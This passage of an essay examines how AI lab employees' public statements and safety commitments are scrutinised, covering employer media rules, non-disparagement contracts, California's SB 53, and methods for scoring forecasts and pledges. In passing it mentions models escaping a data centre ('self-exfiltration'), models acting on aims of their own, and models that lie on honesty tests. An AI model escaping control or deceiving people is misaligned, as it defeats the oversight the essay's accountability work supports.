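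Publication may also have moved some of the argument out of the recorded meetings. Some economists think that committee members who know the public will read their transcripts settle their disagreements informally beforehand, so the record doesn't show them. If lab staff did the same, they would give bland interviews and save their frank assurances for parties and private calls. The dispute over what Anthropic's employees told Habryka shows how hard such assurances are to check.

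The Fed evidence is an imperfect guide to how lab staff would react. Committee members had to attend their meetings, whereas a researcher can turn down a podcast, so the worst chilling effect, refusing to speak at all, could not occur at the Fed. Members also went from believing they spoke in private to knowing the public would eventually read what they said. A podcast guest always speaks in public, and retrospective judging only raises the chance that somebody will compare the guest's words with later events. That is a smaller change, but its effects can arrive sooner, since critics can quote a podcast on the day it comes out.

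The finding about conformity is probably more worrying for interviews, because members conformed when they discussed what to do, and recorded safety plans are mostly about what to do. They showed discipline when they described the economy, a subject they could prepare. If lab staff behave similarly, scrutiny could give listeners better-researched accounts of the risks but fewer independent opinions about the company's plan.

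### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have studied the question in experiments. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on people who expect to justify their views to others. Accountability often failed to improve their judgement and sometimes made it worse. It was most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thought under these conditions:

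- People learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion.
- They don't know what the audience thinks.
- The audience cares about accuracy.
- The audience is interested in how people reached their judgement rather than only in the result.
- The audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience believes tend to move towards that view, because that is easier than thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for reasons why they were right. People who don't know their audience's view and haven't yet committed to one are more likely to consider objections in advance.

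*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) studied people who had already put money into a choice that was going badly. Those who expected others to judge how they made their next decision put less additional money into it than those who expected others to judge the result. A critic who judges a lab's safety plan only by whether it succeeds may similarly encourage its author to keep defending it after it has stopped making sense.

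Long interviews meet some of these conditions. Filan is well informed and asks how guests reached their conclusions. But guests usually know what he and the other hosts think about AI risk, and many have committed to a plan before the interview. Leike had already announced Superalignment when Filan and Wiblin questioned him, so later criticism was more likely to make him defend the plan than to improve its design. Scrutiny would do more good if a lab knew, while still drafting a plan, that informed outsiders would ask about its reasoning.

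Much of this research used short experiments with students, few of whom had careers that depended on their answers. So it is better evidence about which kinds of scrutiny help than about how much they would help at an AI company.

### What employers allow

Guests may also be guarded because of their employer, regardless of outside critics. In a 2025 online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said they thought large companies let employees give interviews partly because they trust them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline. The researcher also thought that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast, and that the programme has a reason to agree because it wants to interview other employees later.

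The researcher guessed that someone who broke these expectations would stop getting permission for interviews, and would probably be fired only if they kept giving inflammatory interviews after the company had told them to stop. This was one employee's understanding, and none of the large labs appears to publish its rules on interviews.

The researcher tried to say only true things in interviews and avoided subjects where they had nothing worthwhile to say. They found technical language helpful because "self-exfiltration" is less likely to make headlines than a model escaping from a data centre. They advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is holding something back, and conceded that one of the researcher's own recent interviews might mislead people who took it as the researcher's full opinion.

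A critic of the labs found this troubling. The critic argued that most podcasts on alignment are cheerfully optimistic and express little of the alarm warranted by a serious chance of catastrophe, and that researchers who leave out their alarm make the public think scientists have the problem under control. The critic thought employees should consider resigning and saying why if their company withdrew their permission to speak because they had said in passing that the race to build superintelligence was reckless.

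The researcher replied that this read too much into an ordinary media rule. The people who approve interviews are responsible for avoiding bad publicity, and they usually have no say in how the company trains its models. An employee might have far more effect on safety inside the company than on a podcast. That is a fair defence of the employee's choice, but it doesn't help the listener, because a rule meant only to prevent embarrassing headlines can still keep employees from voicing the doubts that would have shown how much confidence a plan deserved.

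How freely staff can speak also seems to differ between labs. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion wrote that a global moratorium on AI progress would be much better than the current situation. They said they often expressed such views inside the company with few social consequences, but didn't expect this to be true everywhere. They also thought lab staff in general were less blunt than they should be.

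Employers can also restrict what staff say by contract. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays a Washington Post report that contracts at Google DeepMind in London forbid staff from ever criticising the company, even after they leave. The Post reviewed the contracts and spoke to two current employees. Other staff had checked their contracts after a former colleague, Sofia Liguori, told the BBC that she had ignored the restriction in order to speak against military uses of Google's AI.

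A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Google also said it had removed the part that applies after employment from new hires' contracts, and current staff wanted it removed from existing contracts too. British law protects some whistleblowers who speak in the public interest, but one employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Futurism's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrangement as legally binding censorship. That description is too strong for former staff if Google keeps its word, but someone deciding whether to give an interview has to trust that it will.

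Such a clause particularly damages retrospective judgement. An employee can praise a safety plan when the company announces it, but may be unable to say years later that the company gave it too few resources. The public record would then include the launch but none of the complaints. What outsiders know about Superalignment depends heavily on people who left OpenAI or spoke anonymously.

*OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) reports on an open letter in which current and former staff asked AI companies to let former employees raise concerns about risk in public. The staff noted that the companies have a lot of information about their systems' limits and safeguards that outsiders don't have.

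Labs control written research as well. In April 2025, The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* relayed a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The report was based on accounts from seven current and former scientists. A company may have such rules for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and they don't show that DeepMind restricted interviews. But if papers become rarer, outsiders will depend more on what staff say aloud.

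Communications staff can shape the record without forbidding anything. Hunter-Torricke, who helped Google DeepMind with its public messaging after ChatGPT came out, left in late 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry. He told TIME, "I only told half the story." This is useful evidence of how a lab presents itself, but he now has a cause to promote. He was also describing a career in publicity at several companies, not the editing of any particular interview.

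### Blunt talk under heavy scrutiny

Some lab staff spoke more bluntly than ever in 2026, even as critics were combing through old statements about Anthropic's pause commitment. This suggests that scrutiny doesn't silence lab staff in general. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Hubinger publicly agreed with him. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Abraham and Kalia (2026), in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans*.

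Critics had spent months quoting Hubinger's old comments on the RSP, but that evidently didn't stop him from talking about risk while he still worked at Anthropic.

Senior people at other labs were frank too. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote when he joined its board that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. A month earlier, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) in an interview that she thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk to humanity's existence.

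These examples suggest that scrutiny hasn't made staff less willing to talk about danger in general, but they are weak evidence about whether staff speak openly about plans. When someone says their lab will stop training if a certain test fails, critics can later check whether it did, whereas no single event is likely to prove a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe wrong. Staff could become more open about the risk and more guarded about what their employer will do about it, and counting alarming quotations would not show the change.

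Comparing what people say before and after they leave a lab is a rough way to separate the employer's influence from that of critics. Former employees are no longer bound by the lab's media rules, though their contracts may still restrict them, and critics can still quote them. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind in July 2026 and warned in September that AI could kill everyone. If many people become franker straight after leaving, their employers were probably holding them back. But Chughtai may have said similar things earlier to a smaller audience, or changed his mind, and news coverage misses people who leave quietly.

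Outside critics sometimes react quickly and loudly to what an employee says. In July 2026, Shapira, who hosts the programme Doom Debates, rushed out a special episode about a lab employee's online post. An employee who watched it might well hesitate to post again, but there is no sign that this one did.

### California's rule on false statements

California has also given AI companies a legal reason to be careful about what they say. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids companies that train the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Large developers that violate either rule face a penalty of up to $1 million per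 violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The rule excludes any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A guest who sincerely says that the lab's safeguards would stop a terrorist, without having looked at the test results, may be acting in good faith but not reasonably. If the tests supported the claim and a flaw came to light a year later, the exception should protect the company.

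A sincere plan that later changes shouldn't break the rule either, because the statement was true when the speaker made it. If OpenAI had announced its computing promise under SB 53, the attorney general would have needed evidence that the announcement was misleading at the time, as in the American cases on fraud by hindsight.

Critics of the provision argue that it gives companies a reason to stay silent. A company can't make a false statement in an interview it never gives, so its lawyers may tell staff to avoid podcasts and blog posts. The pressure to stay silent would be strongest for honest but unpopular views, since the company would have to persuade officials that an odd-sounding claim was reasonable. Sensible views can sound odd at first, as some did in the early months of COVID-19.

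Defenders reply that the law also requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models, so they can't avoid the subject altogether. A penalty for lying makes those documents more trustworthy. On this view, the penalty would be harmful on its own but is worth having alongside the duty to publish.

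The critics reply that the duty to publish covers certain documents, and nothing in the law requires anyone to go on a podcast. The incentive to stay silent in interviews is therefore as strong as before, even if the law as a whole makes labs disclose more. That seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because the law could improve the written record and still make interviews less informative.

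How much poorer depends on how lawyers read the good-faith exception. The exception gives considerable protection to a researcher who explains what they know and how they know it. But an investigation would be expensive and embarrassing even if the company won, and a cautious legal department may care more about that than about the likely verdict. It is also unclear when an employee's remark counts as the company's statement. In response, a lab could help listeners by telling staff to say when they are giving a personal opinion, or it could unhelpfully allow only trained spokespeople to appear.

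Under SB 53, a company also may not stop staff responsible for managing serious safety risks from taking certain concerns to the authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. This protection doesn't cover an employee who raises the same concern in an interview, such as on a podcast.

### The "wall of shame" objection

Several people have suggested that a watchdog should keep a public list of the safety commitments that labs have broken. They hope that labs would then have more to lose by breaking a promise, and so would try harder to keep their word.

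The main objection is that such a wall of shame would reward labs that promise nothing. If one lab made ten specific safety commitments and kept seven, while another made none, the first would appear on the wall three times and the second never, although the first has probably done more for safety. Its managers would conclude that they should have stayed quiet. Karnofsky complained that rigid commitments distort a lab's decisions, whereas this objection is about whether labs will make commitments at all.

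One reply is to show missing promises as well as broken ones. A table could have a column for each lab and a row for each thing labs ought to do. A cell would be black if the lab never promised to do that thing, orange if it promised and hasn't delivered, and green if the lab does it. In the example, the first lab would have seven green cells and three orange ones, and the second would have ten black ones. A lab would then look better if it made a promise, and better still if it kept that promise.

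If orange always looks better than black in the table, a lab gains by promising things it doesn't intend to do. To avoid this, the table would have to distinguish a promise that isn't due yet from a broken one. It is far from obvious that a broken promise should rank above an honest refusal to make one, and people who turned down other jobs because of the promise would certainly not think it should.

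A more sceptical reply is that counting commitments is a poor way to judge safety. People who track labs' policies complain that nearly all the policies are too vague to break, and that no two labs use the same terms. A lab can comply fully with a weak policy and still be unsafe. On this view, watchdogs should spend less time on what labs say about the future and more on what they are doing now, such as how well they protect their models from theft.

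This is a good reason not to rank labs by their promises alone. But outsiders often can't see what a lab is doing now, and a promise gives them grounds to ask. Without OpenAI's figure of 20%, Kahn's sources could only have said that the team wanted more chips, which is true of most research teams. Critics can also reduce the incentive to stay quiet by crediting labs for specific promises they keep and by accepting well-explained changes, as in the last row of the researcher's choices above.

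### How to measure the effect on interviews

No published study appears to have compared what lab staff say in interviews before and after outsiders began to scrutinise them. The evidence from labs consists of individual accounts, and the better studies are of other institutions. Existing transcripts would be enough for a modest first comparison.

Researchers could collect every interview with lab staff on several long-running programmes, along with the same programmes' interviews with academics and people at independent research groups. The independent guests face the same hosts and follow the same news, but don't work for a large company they might embarrass. Researchers could then compare how candid each group was before and after May 2024, when Superalignment ended and critics began to revisit its promises, or before and after the February 2026 dispute over Anthropic's policy.

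Coders who don't know the date or the guest's employer would then count statements about future action that include a number, a deadline or a clear condition. They would also count refusals to answer, stock phrases that colleagues repeat, and plain admissions of ignorance. Removing names from a transcript won't always hide who is speaking, so the coders should record when they recognise a guest.

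Suppose lab staff made 6 specific statements per hour before the dividing line and 4 after it, while independent guests went from 3 to 2.5. The rate for lab staff fell by 1.5 more than the rate for independent guests, and scrutiny of the labs might account for that difference. With only a few dozen interviews, though, a couple of talkative guests could produce a difference of that size by chance.

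Later interviews might also be vaguer only because the guests are different, since many of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Following the same guests over time would help, but few people have appeared often enough. A host who has read about a broken promise will also ask harder questions, so coders should compare answers to similar questions, such as what the lab would do if its safeguards weren't ready.

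Hosts could supply information missing from the transcripts, such as who declined an invitation, which companies asked to review an episode and what guests cut afterwards. Even anonymous yearly totals would show whether refusals had become more common. Programmes could also record when a company changed its media rules, which would help distinguish the effect of employer control from that of fear of critics. Researchers could ask lab staff about both directly in a confidential survey, though people are more likely to blame critics than themselves for a vague answer.

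To interpret a drop in specific statements, researchers would need to check what share of their promises the labs kept. A larger share would probably mean that scrutiny had made staff more careful, but an unchanged share would mean that listeners had lost information without getting more reliable promises. Many of the plans that staff described in 2026 can't be checked for several years, so the first results could measure only how specific the statements were.

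## Scoring recorded statements and deciding what should follow

One failed forecast or broken promise is weak evidence of how reliable a speaker or lab is in general. Judging many statements together is fairer, but the method has to suit the kind of statement. A scorer can measure how close a forecast's probability came to the result, and can check whether a lab kept a pledge. A scorer can't judge whether a lab followed a conditional plan until the plan's condition arises.

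### Forecasts with probabilities

The standard measure for forecasts is the Brier score. It is the mean squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a lab researcher makes three forecasts in an interview.

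| Invented forecast | Probability | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab will publish a safety report with its next model | 90% | It did (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Outside testers will see the model before release | 70% | They didn't (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| A rival will release a better model first | 20% | It didn't (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Her score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so she did better than that despite being wrong about the testers. If she had put the testers at 95%, she would have scored 0.32, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

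An interviewee gets the best expected score by giving her honest probability. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30, which is worse, by claiming to be certain.

Speakers often use words like "probably" instead of numbers. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that marks public predictions about that year, includes examples of both. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. The post marks this as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. If "probably" can mean anything from 51% to 90%, his score would be between 0.26 and 0.81, too wide a range to be useful.

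Leike's 85% forecast for Superalignment has no deadline, so nobody can score it yet. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can score well by forecasting near-certainties. With only three forecasts, luck may matter more than skill.

### Pledges

Political scientists have a well-tested method for scoring promises. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, applied it to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They picked out the pledges in each party's programme, then used laws, budgets and other records to decide whether the government had fulfilled each one fully, partly or not at all.

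To count as a pledge, a statement had to commit the party to something that a researcher could later check. "We will" qualified, as did softer wording such as "we support" if the support was unequivocal. A promise that the government would show respect for families didn't qualify, however firmly the party put it. This definition covers both intentions and commitments, so anyone applying it to interviews should also record which one the speaker expressed.

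In an accepted manuscript of their study, Thomson and colleagues report testing whether different coders would reach the same answers. Nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of a Canadian party's 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99, and any two researchers agreed on 74% on average. Seven researchers then judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 other pledges, and their average agreement was 93%.

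The coders therefore had more trouble agreeing on what counted as a pledge than on whether a government had kept it. Agreeing on what counts as a pledge would probably be even harder with interviews, since people are vaguer in conversation than in a manifesto. The specialist on each country gave the other coders the evidence to judge, so the 93% measures how closely coders agreed when they had the same evidence. It doesn't measure whether they would have found the same evidence on their own, and finding evidence is usually the hard part with labs.

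Simple agreement can also be misleadingly high when most promises have the same result. Suppose two coders each mark 80% of a lab's promises as kept. If they picked those promises at random, they would still agree on 68% of the promises (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If the coders actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

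Thomson and colleagues found that parties that went on to govern fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges at least partly, and some fulfilled well over 80%. In the manuscript, which covered slightly fewer campaigns, the overall figure was 59%. Yet the manuscript also cites a survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that elected politicians try to keep their promises. Critics who have a strong impression that labs break their promises should count how many were kept and broken before relying on that impression.

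Parties that governed alone kept more pledges than parties in coalitions. A lab that promised some of its own computing power is more like a party governing alone, so it has less excuse for failing than a lab whose promise depended on its rivals.

For this purpose, the method's category "at least partly fulfilled" is too broad. If OpenAI had given 10% of its July 2023 computing power to aligning superintelligence instead of the promised 20%, a coder could mark the promise as partly kept, the same mark OpenAI would get for delivering 19%. When a promise includes a number, it is better to report how much of it the lab delivered.

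### Conditional plans that nobody has tested

A conditional promise is untested if its condition never arose. Suppose a lab makes 14 promises, ten of which apply only if its models cross certain danger thresholds. No model crosses them, and the lab keeps two of the other four promises. Counting the ten untested promises as kept would give the lab 12 out of 14, or 86%, while counting them as not kept would give it two out of 14, or 14%. The fair score is two out of four, with ten promises untested.

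Thomson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by excluding pledges to leave things as they were from their main analysis, because they considered them a different kind of promise from pledges to change something. Governments at least partly kept 89% of the pledges to change nothing, and the rate for the remaining pledges works out at 56%.

Anthropic's pause commitment needs a further category, "withdrawn untested", because the company withdrew it before it had ever required a pause. Under its current policy, Anthropic also promises to follow stricter standards if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. That promise could stay untested for years.

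Before marking a promise as untested, the scorer should find out who decided that its condition hadn't been met. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this should have triggered safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. OpenAI therefore wasn't in a good position to say that the condition hadn't been met.

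### Trackers and scorecards

AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI labs, lists the labs' commitments on a page separate from its scorecard, which grades the companies on safety. In the post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the author admits to not feeling great about the scorecard's numbers. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, the author answered that they were much better than nothing. A list of commitments preserves their wording so that people can look up a promise years later, but someone still has to find out whether the lab kept it.

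The Midas Project's Watchtower, which was active in 2026, does more of that work. It tracks changes to written safety policies and violations of them, and Gallagher sorts its recent cases by whether a company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. Her example of ignoring them is xAI, Musk's AI company, which had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later, she writes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the threshold didn't apply to models designed for coding.

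That is a strong case because the policy included both a number and a consequence. But a tracker of violations can't show how many promises the companies kept, so it is unsuitable for calculating a lab's overall record. It also tracks written policies, so it would miss an assurance given only in a podcast.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) avoids the first problem by scoring all the companies on the same list of promises, which they made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. But the paper found that the commitments were often vague and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Public information left it highly uncertain what the companies had done, so a low score may partly reflect a company's secrecy.

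Other scorecards are broader. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute graded eight AI companies in December 2025 on subjects such as risk assessment and current harms, and gave few grades above a C. A reader can't tell from a C whether the company broke its promises or never made any.

### Forecasters and labs that grade themselves

People who make predictions know best what they meant by them, but they also have the most to gain from a generous mark. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might progress until 2027. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 early the following year, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. They deserve credit for publishing a result that was unfavorable to their own forecast.

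Some of the grading in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* relied on the team's own estimates. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a team member explained that one particularly low figure came mostly from the team changing its mind about how much AI speeds up research, rather than about how fast that effect was growing. An outsider would struggle to check either estimate. A commenter on the piece also pointed out that nobody can grade a prediction that a model will be "aligned" until something goes wrong. Grades therefore tend to cover what is easy to measure.

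Anthropic promised in 2026 to grade its own progress on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of non-binding goals that came with version 3 of the RSP. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of its grades and of every change to the goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording, so outsiders can compare each grade with the original goal.

| Goal | Anthropic's grade | What an outside coder might record |
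|---|---|---|
| By 1 January 2027, build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them | Completed in October 2026; the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons | Kept early, though the full write-up is still to come |
| By 15 May 2026, list what an extremely secure research environment would need and estimate the cost | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Kept late, or partly kept if the goal included physical security, which Anthropic gave little attention |
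| By 1 October 2026, check training data and models systematically against Claude's constitution, its document on how the model should behave | Retired on 19 October | Partly kept; Anthropic says it tested its methods less extensively than it had intended |
| By 1 April 2026, report on how long to keep customers' data; within six weeks, set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | Report finished on 29 March; on 5 May, announced no new goal | Kept, though only silence could have broken the second half |

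Anthropic is more candid in this log than most companies are in their reporting, and it volunteered the shortfalls. An outsider might still have chosen harsher labels. For example, Anthropic labeled one goal "retired" although it was partly unmet 18 days after its deadline. Anthropic also describes its confidence of reaching its goals only in words such as "moderate". If it gave percentages, anyone could calculate its Brier score.

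Self-grading can catch things that no outsider would see. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first RSP, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, but no independent party confirmed this.

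### Going back to the speaker

Interviewers can learn what a score omits by asking speakers about their old statements. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Filan asked Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, which parts of the story he considered likely. Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He said vaguer claims would have been more likely to come true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

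A reader who scored every detail of *AI 2027* as a confident forecast would judge it too harshly. But a speaker who explains in 2026 what a 2025 text meant already knows how some of it turned out. So the host should read out the original words before asking for an explanation, and listeners should prefer an interpretation the speaker gave at the time. The host also can't question a speaker who declines to come back.

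### Matching the consequence to the evidence

A vague remark may be worth asking about even if it couldn't justify a penalty. The table lists what each consequence should require, from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | How clear the words must be | What authority the speaker needs | How clear the breach must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question | They can be vague, since the answer may clarify them | Any employee who knows the subject | An apparent gap between words and conduct is enough |
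| A public score | Two coders working separately should agree on what the promise was | The lab published the statement or sent the speaker to make it; otherwise the score belongs to the speaker alone | Public evidence supports a verdict, and "can't tell" is one of the options |
| A change in trust | A clear commitment, or a series of weaker statements that point the same way | The power to carry out the promise, or good knowledge of whether it was true | Well supported, after the lab has had a chance to reply |
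| Legal liability | Exact words that fall under a legal duty | Authority that the law recognises | Proof to the court's standard, often including proof that the words were misleading at the time |

Schulman said OpenAI might want to slow down if AGI came early. That remark justifies only a follow-up question, such as whether the company still thinks so. A scorer could go further with OpenAI's computing promise and fairly mark it "apparently broken", because the published wording was precise and half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received its share. The scorer could also name the evidence that would change the mark.

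Evidence should raise or lower trust only in what it was about. The computing promise is a reason to doubt OpenAI the next time it promises resources for safety, but hardly a reason to doubt Leike, who reported the promise accurately and had no power to keep it. Anthropic's log is a reason to believe what the company reports about its goals, but the company's record on the pause commitment is still a reason to be cautious about its promises to act alone.

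The computing promise probably wouldn't support legal liability. It had no delivery schedule, the main witnesses are anonymous, and nothing public shows that OpenAI was insincere when it made the promise.

Even a written policy can be hard to enforce. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. Even so, the allegation depended on whether one passage was ambiguous.

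A lab's legal liability can also depend on a weaker document than the one people rely on. Gallagher writes that Anthropic satisfied SB 53 with a separate document that is much thinner than the RSP and sets no binding safeguards for its risk levels. Anyone assessing Anthropic's legal liability should therefore read that document rather than the RSP, which staff discussed on podcasts.

### Interviews as evidence in court

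Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, tested whether founders' old statements can bind an AI company. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he wanted Altman, Brockman and Microsoft to give up as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and that a jury would advise the judge.

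The evidence that attracted attention was private messages and sworn testimony. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes text messages between Altman and Mira Murati from the days after the board removed him, and video testimony from Helen Toner, a former director. Toner was speaking as a witness, not as a podcast guest. It is unclear from the press coverage whether the jury also heard any media interviews.

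PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about emails in which he had discussed making OpenAI an ordinary for-profit company. Musk objected that the questions were designed to trick him and that any simple answer would mislead the jury. The judge, who unlike a podcast host could compel an answer, then told him to say whether it was true or false that OpenAI was formed as a nonprofit.

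American courts can admit interviews too. The hearsay rule generally bars statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it doesn't cover what employees said about their work while they worked for a company, if an opponent offers the statements against that company. A litigant could probably use Leike's 2023 interviews against OpenAI. His May 2024 posts are less likely to qualify because he wrote them after resigning, so the litigant might need him to testify in person.

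Whoever offers a recording also has to show that it is genuine. If they play only a clip, Rule 106 lets the other side insist on the rest of the conversation where fairness requires it. An admitted recording proves only what the speaker said. The court would still have to decide whether the words were a promise and whether anyone had a legal right to rely on them.

### Credit for announcing a change

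Labs have no reason to announce that they are withdrawing a promise, or to explain why, if scorers mark them the same as labs that quietly break one. A public explanation also lets critics check the lab's reasons against the seven tests for telling revision from abandonment. Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's open withdrawal to a promise the company wouldn't follow.

The objection is that a lab could win praise for a strict promise, withdraw it shortly before it became hard to keep, and then win more praise for its candour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the change left Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, however openly it made the change.

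The objection is correct for some scoring systems. If a lab gets 1 point for keeping a promise, half a point for openly withdrawing one, and nothing if it never made one, it can gain points by making promises it already plans to withdraw.

A better system would give 1 point for a kept promise, deduct 1 for an open withdrawal and deduct 3 for a silent breach. Withdrawing a promise openly would then always score 2 points more than breaking it silently, but still less than never having made it. A lab that keeps a promise with probability p and otherwise withdraws it openly can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, so making the promise raises its expected score only if the lab is more likely than not to keep it.

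These numbers are invented, and a scorer could reasonably choose others. Scorers shouldn't penalize a lab for revising a promise if the new one protects people at least as well. Anthropic has said it will try not to make its goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out, which is a useful standard for such cases. To apply it, outsiders need to see the old goal next to the new one, so a promise should stay on the public list after the lab withdraws it.
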